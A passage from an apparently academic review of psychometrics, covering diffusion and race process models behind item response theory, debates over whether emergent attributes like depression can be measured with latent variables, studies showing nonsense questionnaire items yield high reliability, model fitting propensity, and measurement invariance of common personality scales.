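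The attention-based model was tested on 4,899 first-year students at Dutch teacher training colleges, who chose between two answers on each of 50 spelling items. Its main competitor was Wim van der Linden's hierarchical model, a popular way to analyse response times without a theory of how people respond. The hierarchical model combines an IRT-type model of accuracy with a separate model of response times and lets ability and speed correlate. The attention-based model fitted better (an AIC of about 696,000 against 907,000), although it had half as many parameters.

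The comparison with the Q-diffusion model used only 200 students and 15 items because that model takes so long to estimate. The Q-diffusion model did better on the AIC (7,680 against 7,995), while the attention-based model did better on the BIC (9,370 against 10,365), which penalises extra parameters more heavily. When Boehm and colleagues withheld part of the data, the two models predicted it about equally well.

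Van der Maas also co-wrote this paper, yet the attention-based model defines the drift rate as ability plus easiness, the form that he and his colleagues had rejected for ability tests ten years earlier. The model therefore allows students to do worse than chance. It predicts the withheld answers about as well as the Q-diffusion model, so the spelling data do not show whether ability has a natural zero.

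Boehm and colleagues also found that students with more advanced prior schooling had higher estimated drift rates. They take this as evidence that the estimates reflect speed of information processing. The evidence is weak, because better-educated students would probably do better on any sensible score from a spelling test.

### Other processes with the same equation

Tuerlinckx and De Boeck also derived the two-parameter model from a second process, a race between the answers. The question activates a number of information nodes for each answer, and the first node to finish determines what the person says. The number of nodes for each answer depends on the person and the item. If the average is 10 and θ − b = 0.5, one answer has 10 × exp(0.5) = 16.5 nodes and the other has 10 × exp(−0.5) = 6.1. If all the nodes work independently, the first answer wins with a probability of 16.5/(16.5 +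 6.1) = 0.73, the same as in the diffusion model with a = 2.

In the race model, an item's discrimination depends on how independent the nodes are. If the nodes for the same answer tend to finish together, having more of them helps less. The discrimination may then be 1 instead of 2, and the first answer wins only 62 percent of the time. The diffusion model also gives 62 percent if a = 1, so the two models predict the same proportion of each answer.

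In the two models, discrimination has opposite effects on decision time. Raising it from 1 to 2 in the diffusion model makes the average decision nearly four times as long, because people collect more evidence. In the race model, the same change makes the average decision about 3.5 times shorter (if the nodes' finishing times follow an exponential distribution), because more nodes are effectively competing.

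To see which process fits better, Tuerlinckx and De Boeck used data from 96 students who had been given pairs of opposite traits, one neurotic and one emotionally stable, and had chosen the trait in each pair that described them better. The ordinary IRT model fitted the choices on the ten analysed pairs well. When response times were included, the race models fitted better than the diffusion models, which predicted more very long times than the students had produced. The best version allowed for a delay before neurotic answers. The data set is small, but it concerns a bipolar trait, the kind for which the diffusion model was supposed to justify IRT.

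Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026), in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, derive the same equation from a third process, in which the running total has no boundaries and tends to drift back to the value a(θ − b) when noise carries it away. The answer depends only on whether the total is above or below zero when it is observed. After a long time, the probability that it is above zero settles at exactly the IRT value, whatever the person's first impression was. In this process, discrimination does not depend on how much evidence people require, and further thinking neither helps nor harms once the probability has settled.

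To predict response times, Majumdar and Bhaktha have to put boundaries back, which generally makes the probabilities differ from those of IRT. The resulting model implies that a person's early answers are less accurate than late ones if their ability is above the item's difficulty, and more accurate if it is below. In the basic diffusion model with an unbiased start, by contrast, a person's right and wrong answers to the same item take equally long on average. Using the new model on mathematics data from PISA 2018, the international survey of 15-year-olds, they found that items of similar difficulty could take quite different amounts of time. The model predicted withheld answers nearly as accurately as the hierarchical model, though in places it did not match the observed relation between accuracy and time.

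The three derivations partly weaken the black box objection by showing that the IRT equation is compatible with specific theories of how people answer. But this also means that a good fit to the answers cannot support one of these theories over the others. The discrimination parameter could reflect caution, the independence of information nodes, or how strongly ability and difficulty determine where the evidence settles.

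Questionnaires with more than two response options raise the same problem. Kang, Molenaar and Ratcliff (2023), in *A Modeling Framework to Examine Psychological Processes Underlying Ordinal Responses*, built three process models for items that people answer on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In all three, respondents gather evidence from memory about how well a statement fits them, but the models differ in how this evidence becomes a response. All three described the answers and response times for three motivational traits reasonably well, and which model fit best depended on the trait. The processes behind two questionnaires may therefore differ even if the same factor model fits both. Kang and colleagues consider a good fit necessary, but not sufficient, for accepting a process model.

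### From depression to drift rate

A process model can also change a conclusion about an attribute. People with depressive symptoms who respond slowly in an experiment may do so because they process the evidence less efficiently, are more cautious, or take longer to press the key. An average response time combines all three. Vandekerckhove (2014), in *A cognitive latent variable model for the simultaneous analysis*, separates them by applying a factor model to the parameters of the diffusion model instead of to the raw scores. He estimates the two models together, so uncertainty about a person's drift rate, which measures how efficiently they process evidence, carries over to the conclusions about the factors.

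The data came from 99 people who repeatedly studied four words and then judged whether a test word had been among them. In the hard trials, the test word was not in the current set but had been in the previous one, so it still seemed familiar. The words were negative, positive or neutral. Participants also filled in questionnaires about depression and rumination, the habit of dwelling on one's low mood.

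| Factor | Loading of depression score | Loading of rumination score |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a familiar negative word | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Rejecting a familiar positive word | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Caution | −0.46 | −0.51 |

According to the best-fitting of ten models, people with more symptoms of depression were less cautious and were worse at dismissing a negative word they had just seen, but not a positive one. A conventional analysis of average response times found only that the delay on the hard trials explained 6 percent of the variance in depression scores. It found no significant relation with rumination and could not have shown whether efficiency or caution was responsible.

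The first result agrees with theories in which negative thoughts linger in depressed people. The rest of the solution is harder to interpret. Vandekerckhove describes the loadings on general ability at the task as close to zero, but the paper's appendix lists them as 0.34 for depression and 0.36 for rumination. Taken at face value, the appendix values would mean that people with more symptoms were somewhat better at the task overall.

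Even this model explains only part of how an answer is produced. It describes how a drift rate leads to a keypress, but its link between depression and the drift rate is just another loading. Likewise, the IRT derivations treat the drift rate as ability minus difficulty without explaining how a pupil gets evidence from a question about fractions.

Drift rate and caution are also latent variables, so researchers need independent evidence that the estimates measure what they are supposed to. They have an advantage over researchers who study intelligence, because they can ask people to be more careful and see whether the estimate of caution rises while the estimate of drift rate stays the same. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (2019) describes a blind test of this kind, in which seventeen teams analysed the same 14 data sets to infer what the experimenters had changed between two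 conditions. The teams mostly reached similar conclusions, although their choice of model and method made some difference, and simple methods often did as well as complicated ones. The tasks were simple two-choice tasks, so the results may not carry over to a mathematics test.

### When the box can stay closed

Van der Maas and colleagues do not think every test needs a process model. They point out that when the process is too complex to model, leaving it out can be a strength of latent variable models. A pupil who solves a long algebra problem may try one method, abandon it, remember a similar exercise and check the result. Nobody can write down equations for all of this, but we can still tell from the answers to forty such problems which pupils are good at algebra. Some psychologists go further and hold that researchers never need to examine the process behind an emergent attribute.

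Despite his complaint, Mislevy (2009) argues in *Validity from the perspective of model-based reasoning* that coarse measurement models suit many everyday decisions in school and work. He holds that validity depends partly on whether a model is a sound basis for organising observations and guiding actions in the situations it is meant for. Boehm and colleagues hold instead that validity depends on the psychological processes between question and answer, and they find purely statistical models unsatisfactory as theories. Mislevy's standard, like Kane's, is enough for placing students but not for a claim about what the test measures, because a test on which careful pupils do well could easily be mistaken for a test of ability.

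A model that leaves out how answers are produced can also mislead practical decisions if conditions change. On an untimed test, the two pupils would both solve 73 percent of the items, one by processing the evidence well and the other by being careful. If a time limit forced both to answer with a caution of 2, the abler pupil would still solve 73 percent, but the careful one would solve only 62 percent. An IRT model fitted to the untimed answers would not reveal this difference.

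## If attributes are emergent, can they be measured without modelling what produces them?

Critics of the black box assume that psychologists ought to open it some day. Guyon, Falissard and Kop (2017), in *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology*, deny this. They hold that an attribute such as depression is an emergent property, one that belongs to a whole system, arises from its interacting parts and does not reduce to them. Their argument has four steps:

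1. A psychological attribute is a stable state, or attractor, of a complex system that includes the brain, the rest of the person and the social setting.
2. Such a state is emergent, so nobody could derive it from a description of the parts.
3. People therefore know an attribute only through its manifestations in social life.
4. Latent variable models start from manifestations, so they are the right tool, and researchers can leave out the system that produces the attribute.

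In a longer paper in French, *Variables latentes et propriétés mentales*, Guyon (2019) adds that psychologists would still need latent variables even if neuroscientists understood the brain completely.

### What an attractor is

A system has an attractor if it tends to settle into a certain state and to return there after small disturbances. Suppose that a person has a very large number of possible symptoms and that a share s of them is active today. Each symptom is then active tomorrow with probability

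1/(1 + exp(4 − 8s))

If 40 percent of the symptoms are active today, the share falls to 31 percent tomorrow, then to 18, 7, 3 and finally about 2 percent on the following days. If 60 percent are active, the share rises to 69, 82, 93, 97 and finally about 98 percent. The system has two attractors, at 2 and 98 percent, and a tipping point at 50. Bad news that pushes a healthy person to 30 percent does no lasting harm. If it pushes the person to 60 percent, the symptoms spread and remain even when the news no longer affects them.

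Guyon stresses that attractors are robust, meaning that small changes in the underlying processes leave them in place. In the example, lowering the constant 4 to 3.9 moves the lower attractor only from 2.1 to 2.4 percent.

Network theorists describe depression in much the same way. Guyon and colleagues collect passages in which these theorists call the healthy and the depressed state attractors, or write that traits "emerge" from interacting components. According to Guyon and colleagues, the theorists contradict themselves because they estimate and draw the network of components. If depression is a new property that does not reduce to the symptoms and their connections, a model of those symptoms and connections leaves it out.

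### A "common cause for us"

The argument rests on pragmatic realism, a position between essentialism and nominalism. Essentialism holds that depression has a hidden nature that exists however we classify people, while nominalism holds that "depression" is only a convenient label. Guyon and colleagues follow the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that our categories reflect something real but also depend on human purposes. The ancient Greek category of melancholia, for example, overlapped with depression but was not the same. Each groups people whose manifestations seemed alike to those around them.

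Classifying people can also change them, an effect the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping. Someone who learns that they are depressed may begin to act partly as society expects depressed people to, and their family adapts too. Guyon and colleagues accept that the underlying mechanisms differ from one depressed person to another, but they think the manifestations are similar enough to treat these people as having the same condition.

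Guyon and colleagues infer the common cause by abduction, Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inferring the hypothesis that would best explain what one observes. A psychologist who sees insomnia, fatigue and loss of interest occurring together infers a mechanism that generates all three, and accepts this hypothesis provisionally. The result is a "common cause for us". Insomnia may still also cause fatigue, so they welcome models that combine latent variables with networks. They say that no other model is statistically equivalent to a network of latent variables, which is wrong if the network has every possible edge.

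In *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, Guyon (2018) uses the same position to reject formative models in psychology. He holds that a psychological attribute exists if and only if it has perceptible manifestations. In his view, socioeconomic status and exposure to discrimination have causes but no manifestations of the relevant kind, so they are social facts about a person. A feeling of discrimination shows in what people say and do, so a reflective model suits it.

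Having perceptible manifestations is a poor test of whether an attribute is psychological. Social class has them too, since strangers often guess a person's class from accent and clothes and treat the person accordingly. Guyon may still be right that class is not a psychological attribute, but it would have to be for a different reason.

### Does an attractor reduce to its parts?

The step from attractor to irreducibility is the weakest in the argument. Guyon's French paper defines emergence through computational irreducibility, which means that one cannot predict what the system will do by any procedure shorter than simulating or watching it. The two-state example does not meet this definition, because one can find its attractors by solving s = 1/(1 + exp(4 − 8s)), without following the symptoms from day to day. The mutualism model is another counterexample. Its abilities interact and grow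 nonlinearly, yet one can calculate their final levels directly.

Guyon expects irreducibility because some nonlinear systems are so sensitive to their starting point that nobody can calculate their course. But an attractor is useful for almost the opposite reason, which is that different starting points lead to the same state. Starting points of 10, 20 and 40 percent, for example, all lead to 2 percent. Some systems do settle into an irregular pattern that never repeats, and a mind may be one of them, but that would have to be shown for each attribute.

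If the brain is computationally irreducible, then by Guyon's definition the way to predict its behaviour is to simulate its parts and their interactions. Network theorists try to do this with symptoms, so the definition supports them more than it supports users of latent variables.

The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that even complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions would leave the attribute unexplained. Guyon comes close to this when he calls psychology and neurobiology incommensurable, meaning that they lack common terms for comparing their claims. He also rejects attempts by Rogier Kievit and others to link attributes to measurements of the brain. Yet the philosopher Max Kistler, whom Guyon cites on robustness, points out in *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* that neuroscientists have found the physiological basis of some simple forms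 of learning, including classical conditioning. When an animal learns to respond to a bell, it acquires a disposition that belongs to the whole animal but is explained by changes in its nerve cells. Depression is far more complicated and may never be explained this way, but that does not follow from its being a property of the whole person.

Multiple realisation, the idea that quite different mechanisms can produce the same higher-level state, gives Guyon a better argument. A payment can consist of coins, a cheque or a change in a bank's computer. No physical description captures what these have in common, but an economist can explain prices without one. Guyon notes that people can use different cognitive processes for the same task. If different mechanisms can also produce depression, we could not learn what depression is from a complete account of one patient's brain.

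This does justify a science of persons that isn't a science of neurons, but only as far as the different mechanisms behave alike. Coins and cheques do, in that both settle a debt, but cases of major depression may not. The usual diagnostic criteria require five of nine symptoms, so two patients may share only one. If one recovers with a drug that does nothing for the other, their shared diagnosis leaves out a difference that matters to both.

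Multiple realisation does not favour latent variables over networks either. Borsboom, Cramer and Annemarie Kalis have used network theory to argue against reducing mental disorders to brain disorders. Bornstein (2019), commenting on their article, thinks they should have gone further. If a disorder is a changing constellation of symptoms, he argues, reducing it to a position on a trait dimension has the same faults as reducing it to neurobiology. He starts from nearly the same premise as Guyon but reaches the opposite conclusion about latent variables.

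### Temperature or flocking

The fourth step treats an attribute as the cause of its manifestations. Researchers were already disputing whether an emergent property can be such a cause in 2012, when Cramer and others extended the network theory from symptoms to the thoughts, feelings and behaviours that make up a personality trait. For example, people who like other people go to parties, where they meet more people to like. In a commentary on the proposal, *Fundamental Questions in Personality*, Wilt (2012) welcomed the idea that traits emerge from such dependencies, but objected that no techniques existed for testing the network models quantitatively. Other commentators rejected the idea outright. Cramer, Van der Sluis and colleagues (2012) replied to both kinds of commentary in *Measurable Like Temperature or Mereological Like Flocking?*

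The title of their reply states its central distinction, between temperature and a flock. A room's temperature makes the liquid in a thermometer rise, and the thermometer is not part of the air. A flock of starlings is mereological, meaning that it is a whole made up of the starlings. The flock is real, and an observer can describe its size and shape, but it is not a separate thing that makes each bird turn.

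Knowing that a property arises from many interacting parts does not tell us whether it causes its indicators. That depends on whether the indicators are among the parts, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. Levine takes this requirement from the psychometrician Stanley Mulaik in *the metaphysics of latent variables in psychology*. If depression is the state in which most of the symptoms are active, then saying that someone sleeps badly because she is depressed explains her insomnia partly by her insomnia.

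Guyon and colleagues use two accounts of how depression emerges. When they criticise network theorists, they describe depression as an attractor of the symptom network, so the parts it emerges from are the symptoms. When they defend latent variables, they compare depression to temperature, and the parts are mental processes that give rise to the symptoms. The second account makes it easy to see how depression could cause insomnia. But it depends on a claim that network theorists dispute, that something other than the symptoms makes them occur together. The passages about attractors in a symptom network cannot support this account.

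The defence also requires a sharper boundary between upstream and downstream than exists. Sleeplessness is a symptom of depression, but it also affects the brain. Through looping, a patient's own behaviour becomes part of the process that keeps the patient depressed. Guyon and colleagues accept both looping and interaction among symptoms, so they too must count some manifestations among the parts from which the attribute emerges.

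A state that consists of symptoms can still cause later symptoms, much as a traffic jam delays a driver no matter who is in the other cars. In the two-state example, the probability of insomnia tomorrow depends on the share of symptoms active today, not on which symptoms they are. If a patient's fatigue gave way to poor appetite, insomnia tomorrow would be just as likely, but if the share rose, it would become more likely.

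This is the best case for causation at a higher level, but it depends on the symptoms being interchangeable. In the chain from insomnia to fatigue to loss of interest, what happens next depends heavily on which symptom is active, so the share of active symptoms predicts it poorly. The psychologist Eiko Fried argues that the symptoms of depression are not interchangeable. Guyon and colleagues report this argument and agree that depression is a fuzzy category, but they do not discuss how the lack of interchangeability affects their common cause.

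Interventions can mislead here as well. Suppose a patient is at the upper attractor, with 98 percent of the symptoms active. A treatment that removes a third of them leaves 65 percent, and the removed symptoms return within a week or so. A treatment that removes 60 percent of them leaves 39 percent, and the rest then disappear without further treatment. An untouched common cause would bring the symptoms back in both cases, so someone who had tried only the weaker treatment would have good evidence for a common cause even though there is none.

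### Which model, and of whom?

The two-state example also gives Guyon and colleagues some support, because its upstream system can be left out of the measurement model. Each symptom is active with a probability of 0.02 at the lower attractor and 0.98 at the upper one. Within each state, the symptoms on any one day are unrelated, so local independence holds. A latent variable model with two types of people would therefore find both states from the symptoms alone, without any information about the connections that produced them.

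But the usual model of depression has a continuous scale of severity, which would be wrong in this example. If each person instead had their own attractor, as under mutualism, a continuous scale might be right. Knowing that an attribute is emergent isn't enough to determine which of these holds. Correlations alone aren't enough either, as we saw with the two kinds of pupil.

Calling an attribute emergent doesn't settle whether the arrows in a measurement model run from the attribute to its indicators or from the indicators to the attribute. Keith Widaman, a psychometrician, has described a formatively measured attribute as emerging from its indicators. Guyon dismisses this as an "explanatory artifice", arguing that such a property has no manifestations of its own. Yet if depression is an attractor of a symptom network, Widaman's use of "emerging" fits it at least as well as Guyon's, because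 the symptoms then make up the state.

The instrumentalist reading also remains possible. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism*, complains that many writers now treat realism as the only viable view of psychological measurement and leave anti-realists with the burden of proof. A reader could accept the first three steps of Guyon's argument but side with Peterson on the fourth, holding that the attribute may be an attractor while the estimated factor is a compact description of how people's answers vary.

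An attractor also belongs to one person over time, whereas most factor analyses compare many people on a single occasion. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden pointed out the gap between group and individual, which is especially plain for attractors. A person with 30 percent of the symptoms today may be on the way down to 2 percent or may have a resting state at 30, and a single questionnaire cannot show which. Better evidence would be that the person returns to the same state after a disturbance. Guyon cites research that treats self-esteem as a process over time, in which Grégory Ninot and Marie-Françoise Costalat-Founeau describe a slowly changing equilibrium in healthy people and a systematic return to the same attractor in depressed people.

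Guyon later gave more weight to this problem. In *Quantification in Experimental Psychology and Pragmatic Epistemology* (2021), he still holds that attributes are emergent, but describes a statistical model in psychology as an average "to which no one corresponds". He also grants that group regularities do not apply to individuals without further discussion, and that a good fit cannot show a model to be the correct one. These concessions are sensible, but they remove most of the confidence with which the 2017 article inferred a real property of the person from manifestations.

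Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to that article, though later authors have faced the same tension. Godman (2024) argues in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology* that latent variables do well if a scientific category only has to classify and predict successfully. They do badly if psychological categories are supposed to concern persons, because research on latent variables rests largely on comparisons between individuals. Guyon and colleagues want a category that is justified by practice and is also a property of the person.

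### When would the category be wrong?

If social practice helps determine what depression is, it is unclear how a whole society could be mistaken about it. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, claimed that enslaved people ran away because of a mental illness he called "drapetomania". Its supposed manifestations were easy to perceive, slaveholders saw them as belonging together, and the category suited their purposes. The rule that an attribute exists if and only if it has perceptible manifestations does not exclude drapetomania.

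Guyon rejects relativism, and would presumably answer that a category depends on reality as well as on practice. He expects psychologists to renegotiate their categories and sometimes abandon them, as they did with melancholia. This is a fair answer, but it needs a test that the category can fail. If drapetomania were an illness that made enslaved people run away, it should have persisted after they escaped, but people who had reached freedom no longer had a reason to run. This false prediction counts against the category because it concerns something beyond the manifestations that defined it. Manifestations and social agreement are therefore not enough to establish an attribute.

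The same problem affects a phrase that Guyon takes from the psychometrician Andrew Maul. Maul's 2013 article *On the ontology of psychological attributes* is one of Guyon's main sources. As Guyon presents him, Maul holds that a psychological concept refers neither to a fixed reality outside social practice nor to a construction cut off from physical reality. For such attributes, Maul writes, "the appearance is the reality". This is plausible for pain, since someone who feels they are in pain is in pain. It is much less plausible for verbal ability, because a pupil who has memorised a speech can seem more fluent than they are.

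The phrase also sits badly with the factor model, whose error term would have nothing to represent if appearance and reality were the same.

Guyon goes further in his French paper, claiming that a mental property exists only if somebody perceives it. He allows that depressed people may not notice their own depression, as long as those around them do. But doctors use screening questionnaires partly to find patients whose depression nobody has recognised, such as a man whose family thinks he has become lazy. It would be odd to say that he was not depressed until he filled in the form. The 2018 wording, "perceptible" manifestations, avoids this problem because it requires only that someone could have noticed. But adopting it means separating the attribute from how the man appears to others, and so giving up the claim that the appearance is the reality.

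A more defensible version would let society draw the boundary of a category without letting it decide who falls inside. A country can choose 18 or 21 as the age of adulthood, but it cannot choose how old Anna is, or whether 18-year-olds drive more safely than 17-year-olds. *Demarcation, instantiation, and individual traits* (Koi, 2021) defends a realist social ontology for mental disorders, on which their social character does not make them unreal. For depression, the more defensible version would let psychiatrists partly decide how many symptoms are enough, but not whether a particular patient has them or whether people above the line are more likely to lose their jobs or to relapse. If people above the line were no more likely to have outcomes like these, psychiatrists would have good reason to move it or give it up.

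In *Measurement, ontology, and epistemology* (2018), Guyon and his co-authors say that a test needs renegotiating for each context and that validation has to check a number of criteria, so they do not accept every scale whose items correlate. The 2017 argument, however, gives no means of rejecting a scale. The star-sign questionnaire shows the problem if it is used in a community that takes astrology seriously. Through looping, people born under Leo may come to behave boldly because everyone expects it of them. Their answers will correlate, their neighbours will recognise the type, and the community will find the category useful. The answers do have a common cause, which is what people believe about star signs. A researcher who took the Leo temperament itself to be the "common cause for us" would be wrong about why these people are bold, and would discover the mistake if a Leo child were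 raised without hearing of astrology.

### What a researcher may leave out

Two parts of the argument survive. First, an attribute should not be required to have a particular place in the brain. Depression or extraversion can be real without one structure that all depressed or extraverted people share, and failure to find such a structure is not evidence that the attribute doesn't exist. Second, one can sometimes detect a state without modelling what produces it. For example, a police officer in a helicopter can measure the length of a traffic jam without knowing why each driver braked.

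The officer can leave out different details depending on the question. The length of the jam and the speed of the cars are nearly enough to tell drivers how long the delay will be, but finding out whether a lower speed limit would prevent the next jam requires studying how drivers react to the car in front. Similarly, a clinic can use a depression score to decide whom to see first, provided that people with equal scores are about equally in need, whichever symptoms they have. The clinic cannot use the score to decide whether to treat a patient's insomnia or low mood first, because that depends on the connections that the model leaves out.

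*Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023) attributes psychology's uncertain and variable findings to the complexity and variability of psychological phenomena. It describes two current reactions, a retreat from constructs to specific effects and a push for sharper definitions with better measurement, and recommends reformulating the constructs instead. Guyon's principle that psychologists should renegotiate their categories is consistent with this recommendation. It also allows that a latent variable that fits well today may be measuring something that psychologists will later divide or drop.

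## Does a well-fitting model show that the test measures something?

Psychologists usually support a new questionnaire with three results: people answer its items consistently, a model with one or a few factors fits the answers, and the total score correlates with scores on other tests. In 2017 Andrew Maul got results like these from questions he had deliberately made meaningless.

### Questionnaires about nothing

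For his first study, Maul took eight items by the psychologist Carol Dweck about whether people can change their intelligence. He replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word that the philosopher W. V. Quine had made up. One item became "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are", and 400 people said how far they agreed. In the second study, the items were lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler text. In the third, people responded to bare item numbers with no statement beside them. Arias and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, summarise the results:

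| Items | Cronbach's alpha | Common variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | 0.91 | 99% (two factors) |
| Lorem ipsum | 0.96 | 92% (one factor) |
| Item numbers only | 0.96 | 98% (one factor) |

Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of internal consistency, and researchers commonly accept values above 0.7. If k items vary equally and have an average correlation of r, then

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

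With eight items, an alpha of 0.96 means an average correlation of 0.75, which is higher than any correlation in the four-test example.

The gavagai score also correlated at 0.41 with Dweck's original scale and at 0.09 with both agreeableness and openness. Arias and colleagues list the last two correlations as significant at the 0.05 level, although with 400 people a correlation must be about 0.10 to reach that level in a two-sided test.

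Maul concluded that researchers should treat good reliability and factor results as a "default expectation" for survey data. He argued that nobody can rely on these methods to expose a bad questionnaire, not that they never do. Two of the published replies largely accepted this. *Likert or Not, Survey (In)validation Requires Explicit Theories and True Grit* disputes his demonstration but strongly supports his message. *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined* adds that people use the same analyses to justify questionnaires in practical settings, such as holding schools accountable, so validation should also consider the intended use.

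Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, doubted that the questions measured nothing. Someone who reads "gavagai" eight times may decide that it means stubbornness, for example, and answer all eight items accordingly. Since the items are practically the same question, each respondent's answers will agree closely, even if every respondent has a different trait in mind. Raymond Cattell called the result of such repetition a "bloated specific". They argued that items picked at random from different scales would be a tougher test of factor analysis. They also pointed out that researchers typically have to drop and reword items before a questionnaire gives good statistical results.

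### What the respondents were doing

Arias and colleagues repeated the gavagai study with 610 people and asked them afterwards whether they had given the word a meaning. About 81 percent said they had.

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | People | Alpha | Correlation with the intelligence version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Various other meanings | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
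| None | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

Alpha was poor only among those who had given the word no meaning. Some of the others may have thought of a meaning only when asked, and everyone had just answered the same eight items about intelligence. Still, the large differences between the groups are hard to explain unless many people had interpreted the word while answering.

This cannot explain the lorem ipsum results, because few people would invent a meaning for every line of fake Latin. In a second study, Arias and colleagues asked 548 people how accurately seven fake adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. A one-factor model fitted the responses almost perfectly, with an RMSEA of 0.019 (zero is perfect). The fit was poor for seven real adjectives describing extraversion, with an RMSEA of 0.145.

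But the fake adjectives did not form a scale. A model with three types of respondent fitted much better than the factor model (a BIC of 7,701 against 8,749, where lower is better). About 41 percent of people mostly chose "very inaccurate", 8 percent mostly chose the middle option, and the rest spread their answers without a clear pattern. For the real adjectives, the factor model had the lower BIC.

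Different types of respondent can look like a factor, as the two kinds of pupil did in the four-test example. Suppose that half the respondents answer around 2 on every item and the other half around 4, with independent random variation of variance 1 on each item. The gap between the halves adds 1 to the variance of each item, so any two items correlate at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. One factor with all loadings at 0.71 reproduces these correlations exactly, and seven such items have an alpha of 0.88.

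Arias and colleagues also gave people seven meaningful but unrelated statements, and these produced no factor. Factor analysis can therefore give a negative result, as Rhemtulla and colleagues had expected. They also argued that even the nonsense items may measure something. A habit of choosing the middle option exists and affects the answers, so the fake adjectives could be a valid measure of that habit under the causal definition of validity. The good fit was a sign that something systematic influenced the answers, but it did not show what that was.

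### Models that fit too easily

A good fit is also less impressive if the model would have fitted most other data. Researchers usually judge a model's flexibility by its number of parameters, and the AIC and BIC penalise models for having more. But two models with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility. Bonifay (2016), in *Rethinking Complexity in Item Response Theory Models*, gives the example of y = x + b and y = exp(bx), which each have one parameter, b. The first always describes a line with a slope of 1, while the second can describe growth, decline or no change, depending on b.

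*Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach* (Suh, Bonifay and Cai, 2025) explains a measure that takes this into account. The measure divides a model's best fit to the observed data by the sum of its best fits to every possible data set. Suppose someone tosses a coin twice. Model A allows any probability of heads, and model B allows only probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. If the result is heads then tails, the highest probability either model can give it is 0.25, which is its best fit. Over all four possible results, the best fits add up to 2.5 for model A (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) and 1.22 for model B (0.36 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.25). Model B therefore scores 0.20 and model A only 0.10, although they fit the observed result equally well and both have one parameter.

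Nobody can calculate this sum for most psychological models, so researchers fit the models to random data instead. In a 2017 study, Wes Bonifay and Li Cai used seven yes/no items, which allow 2⁷ = 128 patterns of answers. They created 1,000 data sets by distributing 10,000 simulated people at random over these patterns. They then compared five IRT models:

- an exploratory factor model, in which items may load on any factor;
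- a bifactor model, in which each item loads on a general factor and a narrower one;
- two diagnostic models, which classify people by the skills they have mastered;
- a one-factor model that allows for guessing.

The exploratory and bifactor models fitted random data far more readily than the rest. The one-factor model fitted it least readily, even though it had 21 parameters and the others had 20.

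Random data of this kind do not look much like real test results, because their correlations usually lie between −0.2 and 0.2, while scores on mental tests nearly always correlate positively and often strongly. A model that is flexible across all possible data may not have the same advantage with the data psychologists actually collect.

Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, extended the work to 10,000 random tables of correlations between 16 variables. They compared three bifactor models with 48 parameters each. The model with three narrow factors met their criterion in 41.7 percent of the tables, the model with four in 35.0 percent and the model with five in 29.6 percent. They attribute the difference to the number of pairs of variables that share a narrow factor, which is 35 with three factors, 24 with four and 18 with five. For each of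 these pairs, the model can account for some correlation that the general factor leaves unexplained.

Their criterion was very lenient: a model that barely met it would have an RMSEA above 0.2. The percentages therefore show which models are more flexible, not that a bifactor model fits four in ten random tables well by ordinary standards. An earlier study of three million tables, by Bader and Moshagen, attributed differences in flexibility almost entirely to the number of parameters. Bonifay and colleagues reply that that study compared models with different numbers of parameters, so it could not isolate the effect of the models' structure.

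Hundreds of studies support the "p-factor", a supposed general factor of mental illness, mostly by reporting that a bifactor model fits well. According to Bonifay and colleagues, psychologists have mistaken this repeated good fit for successful replication, even though the loadings differ markedly between studies. The good fit of the bifactor model to the Wechsler tests deserves the same caution, because the BIC penalises only the number of parameters.

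### Twenty-six scales in common use

Established questionnaires have meaningful items, but researchers often report little about these questionnaires beyond Cronbach's alpha. In *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, Hussey and Hughes (2020) tested 26 scales from 15 questionnaires with data from 144,496 online sessions.

| Test | Scales that passed |
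|---|---|
| Internal consistency | 88% |
| Stable scores when people took the test again | 100% |
| Expected factor structure | 73% |
| Measurement invariance for age and gender | 4% |
| All of these | 4% |

The 4 percent is a single scale, Need for Cognition, which asks how much people enjoy thinking.

Measurement invariance means that a test relates to the attribute in the same way in different groups. If a man and a woman are equally anxious but the man is less willing to agree that he cries easily, his total score will be lower than hers. To check for invariance, researchers first test whether the same model fits both groups, then whether the loadings are equal, and finally whether people in the two groups with the same level of the attribute give the same average answer to each item.

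In Replication Index's *Hidden invalidity of personality measures* (2019), Ulrich Schimmack objected that Hussey and Hughes's models were too simple. Some people tend to agree with any statement, so many questionnaires include items worded in the opposite direction. This tendency weakens the correlations between the two kinds of items, so a one-factor model fits badly unless a factor for agreeing is added. Hussey and Hughes had left that factor out because most researchers just add up the answers, which assumes a simple model. Schimmack replied that reverse-worded items are included so that the tendency cancels out in the total. He is right about balanced questionnaires, and their totals can be useful even though a one-factor model does not fit.

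The details support Schimmack on the Big Five scales. The scales passed 17 of the 20 tests of equal loadings and equal average answers, but Hussey and Hughes still counted all five as failures because the basic model fitted poorly in each group. Schimmack fitted a more elaborate model to answers from about 160,000 people and found nearly the same loadings for men and women. Women scored 0.80 standard deviations higher than men on the latent variable for agreeableness but only 0.56 higher on the sum scores, so the sum scores had the right direction but understated the difference. Schimmack had partly adjusted the model to these data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than the similar loadings.

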